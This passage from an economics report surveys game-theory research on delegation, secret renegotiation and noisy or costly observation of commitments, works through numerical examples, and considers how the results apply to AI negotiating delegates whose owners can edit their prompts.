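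The market with firms A and B illustrates the mechanism, although the figures are not from the paper. Suppose A sells through two independent retailers, who each pay A a fixed sum in advance and then decide how much to sell. B cannot see the contracts. The outcome in which the two retailers and B each sell 3 units is stable. The price is then 3 and each retailer takes in 9, so A can collect up to 18 in advance payments, compared with 16 if it sold directly.

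If A could control both retailers, it would want them to make 4.5 units in total, its best response to B's 3. Each would make 2.25 units and take in about 10.1, which A could charge in advance. But once the first retailer had paid, A and the second retailer could profit from secretly agreeing to raise the second retailer's output to about 3.4. The first retailer would then take in only about 7.6. It expects this, so it refuses to pay 10.1. If each retailer assumes that its own private deal leaves the other's output unchanged, both end up making 3.

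B can follow this reasoning without seeing any contract, so it expects A's retailers to make 6 units in total and makes 3 itself. B expects high output from A's side because A's retailers cannot trust A to hold output down. If one company owned both retailers, it could agree with A on the total, and each side would again make 4 units. Corts and Neher find that delegation can make a firm more or less aggressive, depending on how its agents compete with one another.

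### When delegation costs almost nothing

The models were written with human agents or firms in mind, so applying these results to AI delegates requires inference. The forward-induction argument looks especially vulnerable because it relies on player 2 spending money that would be wasted unless it changed player 1's offer. An AI delegate needs no fee to persuade it to take the job, and running it through one negotiation may cost very little.

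The table below shows what happens in the ultimatum game as the combined fee and hiring cost falls. The last row adds a non-strategic benefit of delegation, such as time saved.

| Net cost of delegating | Player 2 in person, low offer | Weak delegate, low offer | Either delegate, high offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $1 | −$0.50 | $3.50 |
| 1 cent | $1 | $0.99 | $4.99 |
| Nothing | $1 | $1 | $5 |
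| Saves player 2 45 cents | $1 | $1.45 | $5.45 |

If hiring a delegate cost $1.50, player 2 would be foolish to hire one only to receive the same low offer. At 1 cent, the argument still holds formally, because Koçkesen and Ok require only that the cost be positive and not too high. But player 1 would have to draw a confident conclusion about the contract from player 2 spending a cent.

When the cost reaches zero, the formal argument also fails, because there is then an equilibrium in which player 2 hires a weak delegate and player 1 offers low. Player 2 gets $1 either way, so the presence of a delegate is consistent with a weak mandate. If delegation also saves time, player 2 strictly prefers to use a weak delegate even when every offer is low. Koçkesen and Ok note that a principal with valuable enough things to do elsewhere would delegate for nonstrategic reasons. They set this possibility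 aside in their model, but it may be the usual case for an AI assistant.

Player 1 would then have to base his offer on how common weak mandates are. Suppose 30% of the AI delegates he meets would accept anything. A low offer earns him $1.50 on average and a high offer $1, so he makes all of them a low offer. The tough delegates reject it and earn nothing, and their principals would have done better with weak mandates. As more principals switch, low offers become even more attractive to player 1.

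A principal might restore the signal by visibly paying for a specialised negotiator when a free assistant would have done the job. Player 1 would need to know about the extra cost, and it would have to be more than convenience could explain. Using several AI delegates would not reproduce Corts and Neher's result if one principal controls them all, because separate ownership stops the agents from following a common plan.

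Cheap delegation probably also weakens the protection against renegotiation, because editing a prompt after a low offer arrives could cost much less than the $1 lost by rejecting the offer.

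## The theory of secret renegotiation

A rival who has read a mandate still can't be sure it will be in force when the delegate acts. In the market from the previous sections, the price is 12 minus total output. Firm A's owner publishes a contract under which the delegate makes 6 units. If firm B believes the delegate will do so, it cuts its output from 4 to 3, and A earns 18.

Once B has settled on 3, though, A's best output is 4.5. The owner and the delegate can privately cancel the published contract and sign one for 4.5 units. The price then rises to 4.5 and A earns 20.25, which leaves an extra 2.25 for them to share. If the old contract promised the delegate a bonus of 1 for making 6 units, the owner can pay her 1.25 instead and keep the remaining 2 of the gain. A penalty for changing the contract won't prevent this if the owner would owe it to the delegate, because she can waive it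 in return for a share of the gain.

B can work this out, so both firms make 4, as they do when the contract is hidden. A earns 16, the same as if it had published nothing. Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude more generally that a contract counts as unobservable if the parties can rewrite it secretly and at no cost before the game begins.

A contract is unusually easy to undo for a commitment. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts it with investment in productive capacity. A firm that has built an oversized factory is stuck with it for a while, but the parties to a contract can undo it quickly whenever they all want to. The paper also points out that, with one exception, earlier work on debt and managers' pay as commitments had ignored this possibility.

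### When nothing obstructs renegotiation

Gerratana and Koçkesen show that delegation has no strategic effect if the principal and the delegate both see everything that happens in the game, can write contracts that depend on all of it, can pay each other freely, and can change their contract at no cost after the rival has moved. The only possible outcomes are then the subgame-perfect outcomes of the game without delegates, whether or not the rival could read the original contract.

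The ultimatum game shows how this happens. Player 2 has hired a delegate under the tough contract, which pays her a $1 fee for rejecting a low offer, and player 1 makes a low offer. If she rejects it, she collects her fee and player 2 loses $1. If player 2 instead promises her $1.50 to accept, she earns 50 cents more than she would by rejecting, and player 2 loses only 50 cents because the offer brings in $1. Both prefer the new contract, and player 1 makes the low offer because he knows this in advance.

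The same argument applies to any threat that would hurt the principal if the delegate carried it out. The principal and the delegate would rewrite the contract instead, so at every point in the game the delegate does what the principal would have done.

This result is worse for principals than the one for hidden contracts that nobody can change, where player 1 may make a high offer because he believes the delegate is tough. If the contract can be renegotiated, that belief doesn't help the principal, because even a delegate with the tough contract will accept a low offer once player 2 has paid her to.

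*Entry deterrence via renegotiation-proof non-exclusive contracts* claims an exception, in which a supplier keeps a competitor out by paying a downstream firm an allowance and charging it less than marginal cost for large enough quantities. The paper claims that this works without private information or any limit on renegotiation. The contracts are not exclusive, so the downstream firm can also buy from the competitor. This may explain the exception, since the downstream firm is a customer the competitor hopes to win rather than an outsider hired to play against it.

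### An incumbent, its workers and an entrant

The exception among the early work was Dewatripont's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988). It considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to deter a competitor from entering its market. The contract would keep output high after entry, making entry unprofitable. The competitor reads the contract and decides whether to enter, and the workers' union can then offer the firm a new contract.

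If the firm and the union have the same information, the contract does not deter entry. High output after entry is wasteful for both, so they would agree to cut it and split the savings. The competitor enters because it expects them to do this.

Dewatripont found that the contract can work if one side has private information. In his model, the firm learns something about its own profits before the union makes its new offer. Suppose, using figures that are not from the paper, that cutting output would cost the workers $4 million and save the firm $10 million if demand is weak or $5 million if demand is normal. The two are equally likely. A cut is therefore worthwhile in both cases.

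The union doesn't know whether demand is weak. If it asks for $5 million in return for cutting output, the firm always agrees and the workers come out $1 million ahead. If it asks for $10 million, the firm agrees only when demand is weak, but the workers then come out $6 million ahead, or $3 million on average. So the union asks for $10 million, and output stays high half the time. A competitor would earn $4 million if the firm had cut output and lose $6 million if it hadn't, so it expects to lose $1 million and stays out.

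The firm can't solve the problem by telling the union that demand is normal, because it would say the same if demand were weak. In Dewatripont's words, output reductions "may not be incentive compatible". He concludes that private information can make both parties to the contract better off by stopping them from undoing it.

This gives partial commitment. In the example, output falls half the time, and a competitor with a little more to gain or less to lose would enter. The competitor also has to know roughly how much the union doesn't know.

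### A guarantee the delegate can insist on

Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, asked whether a public contract can influence a rival who knows that the parties may secretly replace it. Gerratana and Koçkesen summarise the model in three stages:

1. A principal publicly offers its delegate a contract.
2. The principal and the delegate can secretly renegotiate it.
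3. The delegate learns something that affects her payoff, such as her costs, and may quit. If she stays, she and the other side choose their actions at the same time.

Caillaud and colleagues had circulated a working paper under the same title in 1991. The published version allows secret renegotiation at both the "ex-ante and interim stages", which usually means before and after the delegate has her private information. Gerratana and Koçkesen's summary includes only the earlier stage.

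The public contract matters because the delegate can refuse to replace it, so any secret contract has to give her at least as much as the public one guarantees. This affects what the principal will want her to do. The quantity example shows this, again with figures that are not from the paper. Suppose only A uses a delegate, and producing a unit costs her either nothing or 1.5, with equal probability. She finds out which, but A's owner doesn't. B has no costs.

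If A's owner has published nothing, a delegate whose costs are zero could claim to have high costs and keep 1.5 on every unit that the owner wants from a high-cost delegate. To get her to report her costs truthfully, the owner has to let her earn that much anyway. The owner therefore asks a high-cost delegate to produce less, which reduces what it must pay a low-cost one. In equilibrium, A makes 3.75 units if costs are low and 2.25 if they are high, an average of 3. B makes 4.5, and A's owner expects to earn about 9.56.

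Now suppose the owner publishes a contract that guarantees a low-cost delegate about 4.69. Cutting the high-cost delegate's output no longer saves money, because a low-cost delegate can insist on her 4.69 regardless. The owner now wants 3.875 units from a low-cost delegate and 3.125 from a high-cost one. B can work this out from the published guarantee, so it expects 3.5 units on average and cuts its own output to 4.25. The owner expects about 10.05, even after paying the delegate more.

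| | Nothing published | Guarantee published |
|---|---|---|
| A's output if costs are low | 3.75 | 3.875 |
| A's output if costs are high | 2.25 | 3.125 |
| B's output | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| Low-cost delegate's earnings | about 3.38 | about 4.69 |
| A's expected profit | about 9.56 | about 10.05 |

The owner would now like to cancel the guarantee, but the delegate won't agree, and there is no other secret deal that both would accept. With B making 4.25, A's outputs already earn as much as possible for the owner and the delegate together, so one could gain only if the other lost. This holds whether they renegotiate before or after the delegate learns her costs.

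The guarantee can only raise A's output, and whether that helps A depends on how B responds. Two firms' actions are *strategic substitutes* if an increase in one makes the other firm want to do less, and *strategic complements* if it makes the other firm want to do more. Outputs are usually substitutes, which is why B cuts back when it expects A to make more.

Prices are usually complements. If A and B competed on price, the same guarantee would lead a high-cost delegate to charge less, because A's owner would want the delegate to sell more. B would respond by cutting its own price, which would hurt A. The owner would like to commit to a higher price, but a larger guarantee would not achieve this. The owner therefore does best to guarantee nothing, and the public contract has no effect.

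Caillaud and colleagues use this comparison between quantity and price competition to introduce their general finding that the effect depends on whether the delegates' actions are strategic complements and on how each side's actions directly affect the other principal. They call the possibility of renegotiation "crucial" to the effect. If nobody could renegotiate, A's owner could publish a contract for a high price, and B would raise its price too.

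### A principal who cannot see the offer

Gerratana and Koçkesen study a different obstacle, which is that one party to the contract cannot see the rival's move. For instance, a seller may know whether her agent sold an item but not what price the buyer offered. The contract can then depend only on what the delegate did.

The example is a version of the ultimatum game in which a low offer, if accepted, gives player 1 $2 and player 2's side $1. A high offer reverses the amounts. If the offer is rejected, neither side earns anything from the game. The delegate collects whatever player 2's side earns, and in return she pays player 2 $2 if she accepts an offer and 50 cents if she rejects one.

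| Offer and reply | Delegate collects | Delegate pays player 2 | Delegate is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, accept | $1 | $2 | −$1 |
| Low, reject | nothing | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| High, accept | $2 | $2 | nothing |
| High, reject | nothing | $0.50 | −$0.50 |

Under this contract, the delegate rejects a low offer and accepts a high one. (She takes the job because she expects a high offer and has nothing better to do.)

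Suppose player 1 makes a low offer. The delegate and player 2 would both gain from a new contract under which she accepts it and pays player 2 75 cents. She would keep 25 cents instead of losing 50, and player 2 would get 75 cents instead of 50. But player 2 cannot see the offer. A delegate with a high offer would also want to pay 75 cents instead of $2, so her request doesn't show that the offer was low. Player 2 expects that it was high and turns down anything less than $2. The delegate can't afford to pay that much out of a low offer, so she rejects it. Player 1 foresees this and makes a high offer.

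Player 2's suspicion is reasonable, because the delegate cannot propose terms that both prove the offer was low and lead her to accept it. To appeal to her only after a low offer, the terms would have to charge her more than $2 for accepting and less than 50 cents for rejecting. She would then still reject the low offer, and player 2 would get less. Gerratana and Koçkesen confirm that the high offer survives a formal test of this kind, known as the intuitive criterion. They credit Katz with first showing that commitment is possible in this game.

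In the left-right game, the same obstacle doesn't help. Player 2's side gets $1 if both choose left, $2 if both choose right and nothing otherwise, so player 2 wants a delegate who always chooses right. The delegate again collects what the game pays and owes player 2 a sum that depends on her choice. Player 2 charges her $2 for choosing right, which is all she can earn when player 1 also chooses right. Player 2 has to charge at least $3 for left to keep her from choosing it when player 1 does.

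Suppose player 1 chooses left. If player 2's delegate sticks to right, she collects nothing and loses $2. So she offers to pay player 2 $2.50 whether she chooses left or right, which lets her choose left and lose only $1.50. Player 2 doesn't need to know player 1's move to accept, because $2.50 is better than $2 whatever player 1 did. The delegate is then no longer committed to right, so player 1 chooses left from the start.

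The two games differ in what the uninformed party, player 2, can lose. In the ultimatum game, player 2 receives much more after a high offer than after a low one, so a request to change the terms might be an attempt to cheat. In the left-right game, the stubborn delegate always pays $2, so player 2 can't be cheated.

Gerratana and Koçkesen extend the ultimatum result to games with many possible offers, any of which can be an equilibrium outcome. They also cover markets in which one firm sets its output first. In the market used here, suppose A leads and B follows through a delegate whose owner can't see A's output. A then makes at least 4 units in any equilibrium, so B earns at most 16 before paying the delegate. That is more than the 9 it would earn without a delegate, but well below the 25 that was possible when the contract could depend on A's output and nobody could change it.

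Most of that 25 came from a threat to flood the market if A made too much. Extra output is worth less to B's delegate when A produces a lot, so no payment based on her output alone can persuade her to make more when A makes more. In this market the limit comes entirely from what B's owner can't see, and Gerratana and Koçkesen find that allowing renegotiation adds no further limit.

Being able to read the contract still matters in such cases. *Commitment without Reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015) finds that in games where the players also have private information, a visible contract gives the player who moves second the best payoff that any renegotiation-proof contract could.

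### Delay, and losses that money cannot make good

Renegotiation also fails if one party can't compensate the other. Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) study games in which everyone can see the rival's move and write it into the contract, but the principal and the third party can't freely transfer benefits to each other. Gerratana and Koçkesen report that contracts in a certain class of these games commit even though the parties can renegotiate. A lawyer whose career depends on never settling a particular kind of case might be an example, if her client couldn't afford to compensate her for the damage from settling.

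Time is another obstacle to renegotiation. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics consider a seller who can bargain with a buyer in person or send an intermediary. The intermediary can break off the talks to renegotiate her contract with the seller, but the delay is costly. Bester and Sákovics show that this cost is enough to preserve some of the commitment. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains from delegating. They also extend the model to a market where traders search for each other, and find that the gains from delegation are smaller when search is more efficient.

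### Changing the contract in the open

Much of the trouble in the quantity example arises because the change is secret. If B could see the contract switch from 6 units to 4.5 before choosing its output, it would produce 3.75 units instead of 3. A would then earn about 16.9 rather than 18, so its owner would keep the original contract.

*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (Merzoni, 2008) examines two firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts before the final versions become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can also use them to coordinate on any market outcome that gives each at least what it would get from visible contracts without renegotiation. In the market used here, each firm earned 11.52 when both used visible pay contracts. Each would earn 18 if they shared the market equally at the most profitable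 total output. Merzoni's result includes this outcome, which benefits the owners but harms their customers.

Openness helps only while the rival, player 1, can still respond. Once player 1 has made a low offer, player 2 can publicly replace the tough contract, and player 1 cannot withdraw the offer and has no reason to want to.

### A mandate its owner can edit alone

All these models involve a contract between two parties, and the obstacles to renegotiation arise between them. None of the papers deals with software, so applying their results to AI delegates requires inference. The main difference is that an owner usually needs nobody's agreement to rewrite an AI delegate's system prompt. If the prompt sets the delegate's output at 6 units, the owner can change it to 4.5 and keep the whole gain of 2.25.

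Dewatripont's obstacle disappears in that case. Output stayed high in his model because a union held out for a better deal without knowing what the firm could afford, but an AI delegate does not bargain with its owner over its prompt. The public guarantee in Caillaud and colleagues' model fails for a similar reason. It worked because the delegate could refuse to give up money the owner had promised her, whereas an AI delegate has no enforceable claim on its owner. Bensaid and Gary-Bobo's obstacle also disappears, because there is no one the owner would have to compensate.

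If the owner can't see the rival's offers, the outcome is less obvious. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's game, player 2 refuses to relax the contract because it fears losing the $2 that the delegate owes after a high offer. The owner of an AI delegate receives the proceeds directly, so it has no such payment to protect. If it changes "reject low offers" to "accept anything", it loses nothing if the offer was high and gains $1 if the offer was low. An owner that is certain the offer was high has no reason to make the change, so the threat could still work in theory, much as it can with a hidden contract. But any doubt would make the change worthwhile. In practice, many owners can also see the offers by reading the conversation.

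Delay is the obstacle most likely to remain. Two AI systems might finish bargaining before a person could edit a prompt, and retraining a model takes far longer. But delay protects the mandate only from changes made during the negotiation. The owner can still change it before the negotiation starts, which is all that A's owner needs to do in the quantity example.

Sometimes an owner does need another party to change its delegate. For example, a company that builds its negotiator on another developer's model can't alter the weights itself. But this should do little to reassure the rival if the company controls the prompt, since changing the prompt is enough to change how the delegate bargains.

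An owner who wants to be bound could deliberately bring back a second party by signing a side contract with an outsider. Gerratana and Koçkesen's results also cover a player who signs such a contract and then acts in person, and an owner with full control of its software is in much the same position. With the figures from their ultimatum game, the outsider would pay the owner $2 in advance, and the owner would later pay the outsider $2 if its side accepts an offer or 50 cents if it rejects one. After a low offer, accepting would cost the owner $1 and rejecting only 50 cents. The owner would therefore want its AI delegate to reject the offer, even if it could easily edit the prompt.

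This arrangement works only while the outsider can't find out what the rival offered. If the owner could prove to the outsider, with a trustworthy log of the negotiation, that the offer was low, the two would agree to accept it and share the dollar. Gerratana and Koçkesen note that their own result also fails if the rival's move becomes verifiable later. A reliable record of what an AI delegate saw and did would therefore weaken this form of commitment, even though it might help a rival check the delegate's mandate.

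## The theory of noisy or costly observation

A rival may be able to see a mandate only roughly, only at some expense, or only some of the time. Economists have found that even when the rival's view is nearly perfect, whether the principal keeps most of the benefit of commitment depends on why the view is imperfect. In some models, a one-cent cost of seeing the mandate reduces that benefit as much as complete secrecy would.

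Most of this work concerns a *leader*, who moves first, and a *follower*, who may learn something about that move before responding. In delegation, the leader is the principal, its move is the choice of mandate, and the follower is the rival. The models assume that the leader can't change its move afterwards, so they don't cover renegotiation.

### A report that is occasionally wrong

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the next player observes the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, dropped the second assumption and found that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of moving first.

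The market from the previous sections, where the price is 12 minus total output, shows why. (The market figures are not from the papers.) Suppose A's owner always writes a mandate for 6 units, and B gets a report of the mandate that is right 99% of the time. If B gets a report of 4.5, it concludes that the report is wrong, because in equilibrium it is certain that the owner wrote 6. B therefore makes 3 units as usual, and the actual mandate has no more effect on B than a hidden one. The owner would then gain by writing 4.5 instead, and the only stable outcome is again for each firm to make 4.

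Bagwell's result concerns *pure-strategy* equilibria, in which nobody randomises. With any noise, these are exactly the pure-strategy equilibria of the game in which both players move at once. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) notes that this holds whenever the follower has a single best response to each move.

The noise must also be able to produce any report, whatever the leader did. If reports were never off by more than one unit, a report of 4.5 would prove that the owner had not written 6, and B would respond to it. When any report is possible, a report is evidence but not proof, so a follower who is already certain of what the leader did will not change their mind.

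### A leader who is slightly unpredictable

Bagwell illustrated the result with a small game, whose payoffs Turocy (2016) gives in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and this report adds the labels.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is normal | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, it yields to an aggressive leader and resists a normal one, so the leader chooses to be aggressive and gets a payoff of 5. If the follower sees nothing, the leader does better by being normal whatever the follower does, so the follower resists and the leader gets 4.

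Now suppose that reports are wrong 1% of the time and that the leader is aggressive 99% of the time rather than always. A "normal" report is then equally likely to be a wrong report about an aggressive leader (probability 0.99 × 0.01) or a correct report about a normal one (0.01 × 0.99). The follower loses 1 by guessing wrong either way, so it is willing to yield after some "normal" reports and resist after others.

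The leader must also be willing to randomise. It gains 1 directly from being normal and 2 if the follower yields, so aggression must raise the probability of yielding by 50 percentage points. This happens if the follower always yields to an "aggressive" report and yields to a "normal" one about 49% of the time. More generally, if reports are wrong with probability *ε*, the leader is aggressive with probability 1 − *ε*, and the follower yields to a "normal" report with probability (1 − 4*ε*)/(2 − 4*ε*).

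| Chance that the report is wrong | How often the leader is aggressive | How often the follower yields to a "normal" report | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 25% | 75% | never | 4.50 |

Past 25% this equilibrium no longer exists, because even a follower who obeys every report doesn't respond reliably enough to make aggression worthwhile.

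Bagwell knew of such equilibria but emphasized the pure ones. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his conclusion depends on this emphasis, which they thought game theorists had never justified. They proved that under fairly general conditions, a game with a noisy report has a mixed-strategy equilibrium whose outcome approaches the full-commitment outcome as the noise vanishes.

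The example also has a third equilibrium, in which the leader is aggressive only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01, so the players need a way to settle on one of the three. Van Damme and Hurkens combined Harsanyi and Selten's theory of how rational players choose among equilibria with a later one by Harsanyi, and the combination selects the equilibrium close to full commitment. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended part of the reply to games with several leaders and followers. Unless payoffs happen to coincide exactly, the game with small noise has an equilibrium outcome close to at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise.

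People who learn by trial and error may not reach the commitment outcome. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) compares several learning processes and finds that only one always leads there. In that process, players continually adjust towards the best response to what an infinite population is doing, and Oechssler and Schlag consider the information this requires somewhat unrealistic. In a finite population whose members occasionally experiment, the no-commitment outcome prevails in the long run if the population is larger than 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the error rate, so a 1% error rate requires more than 100 players.

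The no-commitment equilibrium has the advantage that anyone who leaves it alone loses by doing so. In the mixed equilibrium, each player is merely indifferent and has no positive reason to randomise in the right proportions. It is hard to picture a principal who deliberately abandons its usual mandate exactly as often as reports go wrong. The equilibrium is easier to believe as a description of the follower's doubts, for instance if a few leaders in a large population really do behave differently. (Experimenters have since tested Bagwell's claim on human players.)

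### A small price for looking

Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied a follower who can pay to see the leader's move perfectly and otherwise sees nothing. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, the value of commitment is zero, however small the observation cost. A follower who is sure of the leader's move won't pay to confirm it, and a leader who expects the follower not to look plays as if both moved at once.

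Here too, randomising can preserve the leader's advantage if the cost of looking is low enough. Suppose looking costs 0.1 in Bagwell's example and the leader is aggressive 90% of the time. A follower who yields without looking is wrong 10% of the time and loses 1 each time. Looking therefore gains the follower 0.1 on average, which equals its cost, so the follower is indifferent between looking and yielding without looking. If the follower looks half the time and otherwise yields, an aggressive leader gets 5, and a normal leader gets 4 or 6 with equal probability, which also averages 5. The leader keeps the full value of commitment even though the follower looks only half the time.

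In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy (2013) showed that this escape fails in many standard games. If the follower in these games must bear a small cost to see the move, payoffs are the same as if the move were hidden. Their applications include output competition and price competition between firms whose products differ.

In these games the leader can choose from a continuous range of outputs, so it has no reason to randomise. Suppose B looks at A's mandate with some probability and otherwise produces a fixed amount. A's expected profit then has a single peak, so one output is best for A's owner. B can work out what that output is and won't pay even a cent to see it. A then produces 4 and earns 16.

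The follower may still pay to look if it can learn something that it couldn't have predicted. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) compares a contest, where the follower can pay to see the leader's effort but not how effective it was, with a tournament, where it can pay to see the effectiveness but not the effort. In the contest, commitment loses all its value if looking costs anything at all. In the tournament, it keeps its full value if the cost is small enough, presumably because the follower can deduce the leader's effort without looking, but not its effectiveness, which also depends on luck.

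### Why a real follower might look

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that all these negative results depend on the follower being certain of the leader's move. If the follower can ignore a report or decline to pay for it, commitment has value only if the information is valuable to the follower. The information has no value to the follower in an equilibrium where no one randomises or has private information.

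A real follower might doubt the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. If any of these doubts could change the follower's best response, it has a reason to observe the leader's move, and the leader has a reason to influence what the follower sees. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite a 1999 paper by Maggi in which the leader has private information, such as its own costs, and commitment regains its value despite noise, even if nobody randomises.

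Oechssler and Schlag report a result by Adolph that mistakes by the leader can help in the same way. Suppose that in Bagwell's example, where reports are wrong 1% of the time, a leader who means to be aggressive plays normally by mistake 3% of the time. A "normal" report is then more likely to come from the leader's mistake than from a misreport, so the follower believes it and resists. This gives the leader a reason to be aggressive.

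Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer say that they prove nothing new about the value of commitment. Their point is about which assumptions are realistic, and it seems right, but a competitor will still look only if looking is worth more than it costs. Suppose A's cost per unit is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only A knows which. B, which has no costs, will always look if looking costs less than about 0.016 and never if it costs more than about 0.063. Between those figures, either can happen, because A's output varies more with its costs when it expects B to look, which makes looking worth more. B earns about 10.6 if it looks, so even the higher figure is only 0.6% of its profit. A little uncertainty about A's costs may therefore not be enough to get a busy competitor to read a long document.

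### A leader who doesn't know whether the follower can see

In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example, chance determines whether the follower observes the leader's output, rather than the follower choosing. The follower sees the output with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing, and the leader must decide how much to produce without knowing whether the follower will see it. The leader can produce its usual amount or more, and the follower can produce its usual amount or less.

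| | Follower makes the usual amount | Follower cuts back |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes the usual amount | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader expands | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

A follower that sees the leader's move produces the usual amount if the leader does and cuts back if the leader expands. If it can't see the move, it has to rely on what it expects the leader to do.

Suppose the follower expects the leader to make the usual amount, and so makes the usual amount too unless it sees the leader expand. The leader gets 6 by making the usual amount. If it expands, it gets 7 when the follower sees this and 4 when the follower doesn't, for an average of 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. This is no better than 6 as long as *p*, the chance of being seen, is at most 2/3, so play without commitment remains an equilibrium.

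Now suppose that a follower who sees nothing expects the leader to expand, and so cuts back. The leader gets 7 by expanding. If it makes the usual amount instead, it gets 6 when the follower sees this and 10 when the follower doesn't, for an average of 10 − 4*p*. The committed outcome therefore requires *p*, the chance that the follower sees the leader's choice, to be at least 3/4, so that this average is no more than 7.

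The thresholds differ because the follower's expectations affect what the leader can gain when its output is unseen. If the follower sees the leader's output, the leader gains 1 more by expanding than by making the usual amount, whatever the follower expected. If the follower doesn't see it, making the usual amount is better for the leader by 2 if the follower expects that amount, and by 3 if the follower expects expansion and has already cut back.

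When *p* is between 2/3 and 3/4, the leader produces the usual amount a third of the time and expands otherwise. Its expected payoff is 12*p* − 2, which rises from 6 to 7 over this range. The follower benefits from seeing the leader's choice only in this range, where it averages 10/3 with that information and 8/3 without it. Above 3/4, the information is worth nothing to the follower, but the leader's commitment still works because a follower who can see the choice cannot avoid seeing it.

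The sharp thresholds come from giving the leader only two options. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that when the leader has many options, the value of commitment typically rises gradually with the chance *p* that its choice is seen. In the market with firms A and B, for example, A makes 12/(3 − *p*) units.

| Chance that B sees A's mandate | A's output | A's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 16 |
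| 25% | 4.36 | 16.66 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 17.28 |
| 75% | 5.33 | 17.78 |
| 100% | 6 | 18 |

If B has a 50% chance of seeing the mandate and no choice about whether to look, A gets almost two-thirds of the possible gain. If B could instead choose to pay a cent to see it with certainty, A would gain nothing.

### A public mandate that nobody has to read

Posting a mandate on a website therefore may not commit the principal to anything. The rival has to find the page, read it and perhaps pay someone to check it, and checking an AI system may be expensive. If the rival thinks it already knows what the mandate says, it won't look, and A's owner then has no reason to write anything but 4. Sending the mandate to the rival at the start of every negotiation might work better, even if some copies never arrive.

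The rival may not want to see the mandate, though. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that the harm to a follower comes from the leader knowing that the follower is informed. In their game, the follower gets 6 if everyone knows it can't see and 2 if everyone knows it can. B earns 16 when A knows it can't see the mandate and 9 when A knows it can, so B would gain from a visible policy of never reading mandates. A rival that negotiates through software could program the software to discard them. Without such a commitment, B would accept a small fee from A to look. If B could credibly refuse, it would want at least 7, which is more than the 2 that A gains from being seen.

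A rival may also be able to check part of a mandate more easily than the whole. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) raises this problem for security work, where an attacker may be able to see some aspects of a defender's behaviour but not others. In the market, B needs to know only that A's delegate must make at least 6 units. A would prefer to make 4.5 units against B's 3, but the minimum rules this out, so A makes exactly 6 and earns the full 18.

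Showing part of a mandate does not always help. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies a leader who can commit only to a set of actions and remains free to choose within it. If the available sets are separate ranges that together cover every action, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs without commitment and with full commitment. With other kinds of sets, the leader can do worse than with no commitment.

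Threats are less vulnerable to observation costs, just as they are less vulnerable to secrecy. In the ultimatum game, suppose again that 30% of the AI delegates player 1 meets would accept anything. If he can't read their mandates, he makes them all a low offer and averages $1.50. If he can, he makes low offers to the weak delegates and high offers to the tough ones, and averages $2.20. He would therefore pay up to 70 cents to read each mandate, and principals would start to benefit from giving tough mandates.

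As more principals switch to tough mandates, player 1 has less reason to read them. If reading costs 10 cents, he stops once fewer than 2.5% of delegates are weak, but by then he makes high offers to everyone anyway. Principals gain nothing by going back to weak mandates, and if enough did, he would start reading again.

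## Laboratory experiments on seen and unseen commitments

In Bagwell's pure-strategy equilibrium, a leader gains nothing from committing if there is any chance that the follower gets a wrong report, but in van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, the leader keeps almost the whole gain. Huck and Müller ran an experiment to test which equilibrium better describes what people do.

### Followers who believe the report

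The 120 participants were economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin. They played a game much like Bagwell's example, with the payoffs below in German marks (the leader's payoff is listed first). The instructions called the moves only "left" and "right".

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is normal | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

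Aggression is the committed move, since it benefits the leader only if it gets the follower to yield. Huck and Müller formed three groups, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. In one group, followers saw the leader's move. In the other two, the leader hid the move in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the false one on the outside. One chip produced a false report in the second group, and ten did in the third. The follower wrote a reply on the sealed envelope and then opened it. Everyone played five rounds in the same role and never met the same opponent twice.

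| Round | Aggressive leaders, no errors | Aggressive leaders, 1% errors | Aggressive leaders, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

The figures in the last two columns rise as the students learn the game, whereas Bagwell's prediction implies that they should fall towards zero. Huck and Müller also ran a ten-round session with 10% errors and 11 leaders. Three of the leaders were aggressive in the first round, and nine were in each of the last three rounds.

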